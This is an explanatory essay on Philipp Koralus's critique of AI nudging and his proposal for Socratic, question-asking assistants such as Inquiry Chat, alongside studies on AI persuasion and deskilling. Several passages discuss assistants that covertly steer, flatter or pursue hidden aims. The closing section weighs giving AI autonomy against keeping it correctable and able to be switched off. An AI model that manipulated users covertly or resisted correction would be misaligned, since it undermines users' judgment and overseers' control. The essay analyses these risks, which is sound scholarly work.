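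The objection about learning follows from the pension case. Any nudge relies on a model of how the world works and which actions lead to good results. If a system built on such a model presents people with most of their choices, they will rarely think through the options the model rules out, so they will rarely discover that it is wrong. The system could update its own model and values, but Koralus thinks this would give it even more control. He adds that people partly find out what they value by making decisions, so a system that helps with every decision could gradually shape the standards by which its users judge it.

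Finally, the more decisions depend on one central set of criteria, the more people stand to gain by gaming it. Companies already sell services that get a client's products mentioned in ChatGPT's answers, just as they sell better placement in search results. Models that learn from the same data could share this weakness even if nobody controls them centrally.

Koralus fears that, at this scale, the mild paternalism of nudging could become "a kind of soft totalitarianism". He also sees it turning into digital rhetoric, his term for automated influence on people's judgments without regard for whether it helps them find the truth.

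Sunstein has kept to his position. In *Liberal AI* (2026), he argues that choice engines can respect autonomy and dignity because people remain free to ignore them. He was due to lecture on the subject at Jesus College, Oxford, on May 22, 2026, at the invitation of the institute that houses Koralus's lab. McCord replied to the paper in the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*. He accepts that a choice engine might pick a better car than its user would, and sees this as the danger. He argues that people develop judgment by using it, so someone who accepts good recommendations for ten years may keep every option but lose the ability to assess them. McCord cites a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work and 17% lower on an exam taken without it. Schoolwork is very different from choosing a car, but the study is more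 direct evidence of lost learning than anything in the pension example.

### What Koralus would have people do

Koralus set out his policy views in May 2025 in *Will AI Kill Our Freedom To Think?*, an essay for the magazine Reason. He wrote it with McCord and Greg Lukianoff, the president of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group. They warn that hidden ranking rules and overcautious moderation could suppress ideas without anyone banning them. For example, they imagine a child with asthma whose parents never hear of a helpful off-label drug because an AI search shows only approved treatments.

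They take three principles from John Stuart Mill, which they call "Mill's Trident": admit that people make mistakes, welcome opposing views, and keep questioning even accepted truths. Constitutional free-speech protections restrain governments but do little about private AI systems, so they ask for other safeguards. They want more transparency about how models work, but note that publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) isn't enough when few people could afford to reproduce it. They also want open competition, with users free to move their data from one system to another.

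The essay announced $1 million in grants for open-source projects, such as an AI that challenges its user's assumptions or a public log of a model's answers that nobody can quietly erase. Awards were typically between $1,000 and $10,000, according to FIRE (2025).

The proposals rely heavily on competition, which may not reward the right things. The social media feeds that Koralus criticizes came from companies competing for attention. Users who can switch assistants freely may well switch to the one that flatters them most.

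### Do nudges work?

Koralus's alarm assumes that AI nudges would change what people do. Yet when he argues that framing effects are not everywhere, he cites *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022). An earlier analysis of 447 effects had found an average nudge effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which counts as small to medium. But journals publish successes more readily than failures. After correcting for this, Maier and colleagues estimated an average of 0.04 and a second team estimated −0.01, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for attempts to change climate-related behavior without payments.

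This evidence helps Koralus argue against Sunstein's claim that nudges are unavoidable, but it also makes a society ruled by nudges harder to imagine. If the usual methods barely work, AI would have to make them much stronger before they threatened anyone's autonomy.

Some nudges can work even when the average effect is near zero. PsyPost's *Re-analysis of meta-analysis reveals no evidence for nudging* quotes Maier and colleagues making this point, and the statistics blog Data Colada objects that readers learn very little from an average of such different interventions. Sunstein hopes that AI could find the right nudge for each person, while Koralus fears that it could. The evidence on tailored messages gives limited support to either view. Argyle et al. (2025) found that AI messages changed political attitudes, but that tailoring them to the reader added little to the effect of a single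 generic message.

### Open persuasion and hidden steering

Conversation with an AI system has much larger effects than the average nudge. In an influential early study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello et al., 2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed, and a chatbot argued against it with evidence chosen for their particular reasons. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the change was still there two months later. Koralus cites this as an early sign that AI can change people's judgments while supporting their autonomy. The study shows that people respond to facts, but the chatbot's task was to persuade, which Koralus says AI should avoid.

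Newer models can be more persuasive than professionals. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with elite debaters and then with 19 British fundraisers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The fundraisers shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more.

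In all of these experiments, the AI argued openly for its position. Koralus worries more about influence that people don't notice, such as when an assistant leaves out some options or always mentions the same one first. The results show that AI can change people's minds by arguing with them, but they don't show that it can change their minds without their noticing.

Hidden steering may well be weaker than open argument, because a system can't easily argue at length while concealing its aim. But Koralus is concerned with years of reliance on AI across every part of life, and a single conversation about one issue is a poor guide to that. Even a very small shift in opinion could matter in a close election if a widely used system produced it everywhere at once.

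*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on whether warnings help, using 60 British policy questions chosen because AI had been especially persuasive on them. A plain label made little difference, as Koralus's comparison with cookie banners would suggest. But telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect by an estimated 2 points or more on every question. A specific warning can therefore give people some protection if whoever runs the system admits what it is trying to do.

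## An AI that asks questions instead of persuading, 2025–2026

Koralus expects AI to influence people's judgments about almost everything, including what they ought to do. In the second half of the 2025 paper, he looks for a way it could do this and still leave those judgments their own. He finds one in philosophy teaching, where a good tutor often changes students' minds by asking questions, without turning them into copies of the tutor.

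### When a change of mind is one's own

Seeing rain through a window changes a person's mind about the weather, and nobody would call that a loss of autonomy. Influence from another mind is harder to assess, because that mind may have its own purposes. Koralus takes two models of such influence from the ancient Greeks. One is rhetoric, which Plato compared to cookery that pleases without nourishing. Koralus's examples of digital rhetoric, its automated form, include social media and shopping feeds. The other model is philosophy, which changes judgments by raising questions that people answer for themselves.

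His example comes from introductory philosophy courses. A student believes that knowledge is justified true belief, and that looking at a watch is a good way to justify a belief about the time. The teacher describes someone who looks at a watch at noon, sees that it shows noon and believes it, not knowing that the watch has stopped. The belief is true and justified, yet most people conclude that the person doesn't know the time, so the student has a reason to give up the definition. Koralus argues that it makes no difference whether the student thought of the case alone or heard it from Bertrand Russell, Edmund Gettier (who made such cases famous) or Socrates, because the student changed their mind as a result of their own answer.

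Koralus explains this with erotetic equilibrium, the state in which a judgment would stay the same under an appropriate range of further questions. He holds that human reason naturally aims at this state. A question that helps someone towards it serves an aim they already have, so the resulting judgment is their own, whoever asked the question.

Phrasing something as a question doesn't guarantee this. Koralus imagines ordering dinner in a hurry from a delivery app with an almost endless menu. He would normally choose fish and vegetables from the nearest good restaurant, and he would probably choose the same after long reflection, because he cares about protein and quick delivery. Then a banner asks whether he has seen what is most popular in his area today. He worries about missing out and orders that instead. The banner removes no options, but fear of missing out isn't a reason he would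 stand by if he had time to think.

The same banner could help a visitor who knows nothing about the city and who might decide, even after careful thought, that local popularity is the best guide available. Whether the banner undermines autonomy therefore depends on the customer's reasons, which a designer can't know without knowing a good deal about each customer. Koralus's alternative needs at least as much personal information as the tailored nudges he criticizes.

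The test also rules out less persuasion than his contrast with rhetoric suggests. A chatbot that argues people out of a conspiracy theory starts with a fixed conclusion, but it seems to pass the test if their new judgment would survive further questions. To exclude a skilled persuader who happens to be right, Koralus needs a further condition about what the questioner is trying to do.

### Why people need not question everything

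A person can be in equilibrium without having asked any questions, as long as asking them would not change the person's judgment. Koralus says people seek this state only "weakly". They have to respond to questions that come up, and change their minds if the answers require it, but they don't have to look for every possible question. Anyone who tried would end up a skeptic or never decide anything.

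People can arrange their surroundings so that quick answers tend to be good ones. Koralus calls such surroundings an "erotetic home" and gives the example of a fridge. Someone who has stocked it with care can decide what to eat by looking inside, and would probably make the same choice after considering nutrition or a trip to the shops. If the fridge contains mainly cake and champagne, further thought is more likely to change the choice. Koralus hopes that AI could turn more of the world into an erotetic home, so that people reach sound judgments with less effort.

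This brings his proposal closer to nudging than he admits. Stocking a fridge is a kind of choice architecture, but it seems harmless because people do it for themselves. An assistant that asked probing questions about every meal would be unbearable, so for routine decisions it would mostly have to offer a few sensible options without asking questions. The user would then depend on the assistant's choice of options, much as they would with one of Sunstein's choice engines.

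### The inquiry complex and the tutor

An assistant also has to know which questions are worth asking. Koralus's answer is the inquiry complex, the structured set of questions that a community of truth-seekers expects a serious judgment on a topic to withstand. Philosophers who disagree about nearly everything can still agree on whether a paper is good, because they largely agree on the questions it has to address. An inquiry complex can therefore exist without an accepted answer, as at the edge of scientific research.

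A philosophy tutor uses such a set of questions. The tutor makes sure that the student knows the main positions and difficulties, then helps the student work through them to a considered judgment. A beginner may have no idea what the tutor thinks, but the tutor's opinion still guides which questions come up. At a minimum, Koralus writes, the tutor raises the key questions that the tutor's own position seems to answer best. The student may answer them differently, and both may end up in equilibrium with opposite conclusions. But the student won't be left with a position that, by the student's own standards, works only if certain questions never come up.

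Koralus wants AI to do this for any subject, but the lab is trying it first in teaching at Oxford. According to HAI Lab, Koralus, Peter Danenberg and Edward Harcourt are working on an adaptive system to supplement Oxford tutorials. Danenberg is a Google DeepMind engineer who co-created a Socratic platform for learning about AI, and Harcourt directs the Institute for Ethics in AI. The three are investigating whether language models can explore a question together with a person and ask questions that help people reason through their own positions.

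### What the software would need

Koralus lists eight requirements, which fall into three groups.

| Purpose | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Helping the user think | Aim at equilibrium with as little mental effort as possible; draw on the inquiry complexes of the user and of communities the user wants to join |
| Protecting the user | Privacy; security against planted instructions and impersonation; user ownership and control |
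| Keeping up with change | Learning from users and other AI systems, with the users' permission; a marketplace of agents and inquiry complexes; modular parts |

Privacy must be stronger than free expression requires, because people would be sharing thoughts they hadn't yet decided to express. If they feared someone was watching, they might censor themselves while still making up their minds. Ownership means that no company or government could change the system's questions without permission, or cut off the service.

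The plan is decentralized in several ways. Individuals reach their own judgments and control their own systems, many communities supply the questions, and many developers compete to build the agents. Decentralization need not mean that everyone runs a large model at home. Koralus suggests that users might store their inquiry complexes separately and send requests to an outside model, using new methods that keep the requests private without relying on a trusted third party. The user would then own the list of questions, but the company providing the model would keep considerable influence, because its model would still determine how the questions were phrased and how the answers were handled.

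Koralus acknowledges that this poses significant conceptual and technical challenges, but sees no reason in principle why it can't be done. Some of the requirements conflict. For example, a system that learns from other systems is more useful but also gives outsiders more ways to tamper with it.

### Inquiry Chat

HAI Lab's *The Inquiry Complex* describes the lab's much smaller first attempt, Inquiry Chat, an open-source proof of concept that takes a user through a set of questions by text or voice. The description gives no release date but cites the 2025 paper, so the software came out in 2025 or later.

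The program works with what the lab calls an inquiry shard, which is part of an inquiry complex. A coding agent builds each shard from a source text as a graph of linked questions, with background material for each question. During the conversation, the program tracks the user's progress towards equilibrium. The release includes two shards from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, tools for making more from other texts, and instructions for building a handheld voice device.

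The lab's description doesn't include a sample conversation, but one based on Mill's argument might go as follows. Suppose a user thinks that websites should delete false medical claims. The system might ask how a website's operators would know a claim is false, and mention Mill's point that people who silence an opinion assume they can't be wrong. The user replies that regulators have tested the treatment. The system then asks whether a mostly false claim might contain some truth, and whether people would still understand why it was false if they never heard anyone defend it. The user might decide that websites should delete only claims likely to cause immediate harm, or might keep the original position with better reasons, and a tutor of the kind Koralus describes would accept either outcome.

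Equilibrium is hard to measure, even with the software in this small form. The software can record which questions a user has faced and what the user said, but it can't record whether the user would keep the same judgment after questions that were never asked. HAI Lab therefore defines the goal as robustness to the further questions in the shard. A user could also get through all of them with careless answers.

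A shard made from one book also falls short of an inquiry complex, which is supposed to reflect what a whole community has learned to ask. A serious answer to whether false claims lose out in open debate now has to address the effect of social media feeds that promote whatever holds people's attention. Mill wrote before these feeds existed, so a shard drawn only from *On Liberty* would omit questions about them.

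HAI Lab reports no user tests of Inquiry Chat, and nobody else seems to have published any. A useful trial would compare it with an ordinary chatbot and with just reading Mill. The researchers could then ask all participants new questions and see whose judgments were sound.

### Telling a philosopher from a sophist

Whoever chooses the questions can steer the answer. An assistant could try to turn its user against free speech by asking only about the harm that false claims do. Each question would be fair, and the user's final judgment would have survived all of them.

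Koralus replies that the questioner must be trying to help the user reach equilibrium, and must be aiming at it too. For him, this separates a philosopher from a sophist, who also raises questions and objections but isn't after the truth. He went further in his Vice-Chancellor's Colloquium lecture of January 28, 2026. According to the text from the Institute for Ethics in AI, he said that only the aim of the conversation, not any fixed sequence of questions, distinguishes a philosopher from a sophist.

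That makes the aim very hard to verify. If a philosopher and a sophist could ask exactly the same questions, a user can't tell them apart by reading the conversation, and Koralus doesn't explain how else the user could find out. Even an honest questioner may give a one-sided picture by raising only the questions that its own position answers best. Students can make up for this with several tutors and a reading list, but a person who relies on one assistant for everything would have only one tutor throughout their life.

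Releasing Inquiry Chat as open source lets critics inspect a published question graph and point out what is missing. A user can also put the same topic to an assistant from a different developer. Neither check reveals anyone's aim, but both can expose missing questions, which may matter more to the user. These checks work less well if the assistants share training data and some of the same fallacies.

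No philosopher seems to have published a direct reply to the Socratic half of the paper. In a related exchange, Benjamin Lang, one of Koralus's doctoral students, proposed personalized AI advisers that reason with people about their values and aspirations, and the philosopher Matthieu Queloz objected that powerful actors could use such advisers to manipulate people. Lang answers in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2026) that a properly built adviser would take in information only from its user once the two were paired, leaving outsiders little room to interfere. Lang concedes that it would be tricky to verify that an adviser wasn't secretly carrying someone else's values. An adviser would also need some built-in assumptions about logic, evidence and how values change, which Lang suggests developers might have to disclose.

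Koralus's system would be harder to protect in this way, because it is meant to learn from other systems and take in questions from outside communities. Lang's sealed adviser would be safer from interference but would receive information only from its user.

Queloz also pointed out that two parties can follow the same rules of discussion and still have unequal power. An adviser could tell users that they had felt differently on 132 earlier occasions, and few people could argue with such a memory. Lang replied that strong evidence ought to be hard to resist, and that a user should respond the same way if 30 close friends and relatives all reported the same pattern. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a person can question 30 friends separately and knows something about each one's motives. The adviser is a single system that determines which occasions count as similar and when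 to bring them up.

### Which questions count?

Koralus concedes that nobody can finally settle what an "appropriate range" of questions is, because that would take another inquiry, and people could then ask which questions belonged in that one.

Koralus gives examples of questions that people can ignore. A scientist doesn't have to rule out an evil demon who fakes experimental results. Someone enjoying dinner with friends doesn't have to consider whether even lovelier friends are sitting at another table, though if the question did come up, it would be irrational to deny that the other table was better. These cases are easy because almost everyone would agree about them. It is much less clear whether an assistant that helps order the fish should mention how the fish died, since some people would consider that central to the decision and others would find it intrusive. Koralus would leave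 this to each user's own inquiry complexes, which respects the user but makes it easy to avoid an unwelcome question.

Communities have blind spots too. Cosmos Institute's *AI doesn’t seek truth, people do* gives an example, although it doesn't discuss inquiry complexes. In 19th-century England, a married woman's property and earnings belonged to her husband, and few men in politics thought they had to justify this. In 1867, Mill asked Parliament to replace "man" with "person" in a bill on voting rights. He lost, but his opponents had to defend their position in public. An assistant trained on the questions that respectable people then took seriously would probably not have raised the matter.

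Koralus would respond that inquiry complexes change as communities learn, and that users can draw on several of them. The question of women's votes eventually became unavoidable in this way, but changing the law took another fifty years. Users could also join only communities that already agree with them. Conspiracy theorists have their own questions that they think any serious person must answer. Koralus limits inquiry complexes to communities of truth-seekers, but someone has to decide which communities qualify.

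### Keeping the skill as well as the judgment

The equilibrium test looks at one judgment at a time, so it can miss the gradual loss of ability that McCord warns about.

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, define autonomy in a way that covers this. They divide self-government within a particular field, such as medicine, finance or education, into the competence to make informed judgments in that field and the capacity to form values and preferences there that are genuinely one's own. They argue that AI support can wear down both, because it often gives no reliable sign when it is wrong and because people's values can shift without their noticing.

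The stopped watch has the same defect, since nothing on its face shows that the wearer should stop trusting it. Among other measures, Buijsman and colleagues recommend that designers specify the AI's role carefully, support users in reflecting on their own practice, and build in "defeater mechanisms". In philosophy, a defeater is a reason to stop relying on a belief or its source. Koralus offers a way to judge whether a particular change of mind was a person's own. Buijsman and colleagues' account complements this by focusing on whether the person could still manage if the system failed. An assistant that met both standards would sometimes withhold its questions so that users could come up with their own.

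### Does the AI have to seek the truth itself?

Koralus argues that an AI system can't support people's search for truth unless it is, in some sense, searching too. It needs enough independence to have a standpoint from which to help. In the January lecture, he imagined Bilbo Baggins, the hobbit from *The Lord of the Rings*, consulting a chatbot that flatters him, which could go badly even if no villain had tampered with it.

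He then asked whether developers need to build significant autonomy into AI systems so that people can keep their own, which he called a "fairly radical question". He said only that "maybe" AI needs some autonomy. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Philipp Koralus delivers a keynote lecture on autonomy and agency* describes the wider goal as "autonomy-preserving intelligence augmentation", but leaves out this suggestion.

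The title of the essay from the Cosmos Institute, which funds his lab, states nearly the opposite position. According to the essay, truth-seeking is something people do, both individually and by arguing with one another. An AI system deserves to be called truth-seeking only if it helps them do this by keeping disagreements visible and giving them the means to test competing claims. The essay's example of a decentralized approach is Community Notes on X, where users add context to disputed posts and a note becomes more prominent if people with different viewpoints find it helpful. Even so, according to the essay, notes can arrive late or never appear.

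The essay's standard has the practical advantage that outsiders can observe whether a system widens or narrows the range of arguments people meet, whereas they can't observe its aim. It also fits a point in Koralus's paper, that an unexpected observation can raise a question just as well as a person can. Rain on a window can do this without having an aim. A printed list of discussion questions can also help a reader, though its author presumably had an aim. Koralus could answer that a list can't respond to the reader, and that choosing a good next question after an unexpected reply takes judgment. This seems right, but it shows only that the system needs good judgment about the topic, and it may not need aims of its own.

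*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) concludes that AI agents are not yet explicitly truth-seeking. They don't independently question their own representations, look for evidence against them or revise core beliefs in response. It adds that they generally can't correct their own errors without outside feedback, but the study it cites for this is from 2023, which is old for a claim about current systems. It proposes rewarding curiosity and verification, and penalizing an agent that reaches its goal by misleading someone. Dirzyte and Patapas (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence be Socratic?*, suggest that a system could also apply the Socratic method to its own processing. This would meet Koralus's demand that the questioner be an inquirer too, but their essay is conceptual and doesn't test the idea.

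Many people who work on AI safety want AI systems to stay under firm human control, so that people can correct them and switch them off. Giving an AI significant autonomy seems to conflict with that aim, and with Koralus's own requirement that users control their systems. The conflict is smaller if the autonomy covers only judgment. An assistant could then be free to disagree with its user, and to raise questions that its user and its developer would both prefer to avoid, without being free to act against their instructions or resist being switched off. Koralus's argument requires only autonomy of judgment, but in the lecture he didn't say which kind he meant.
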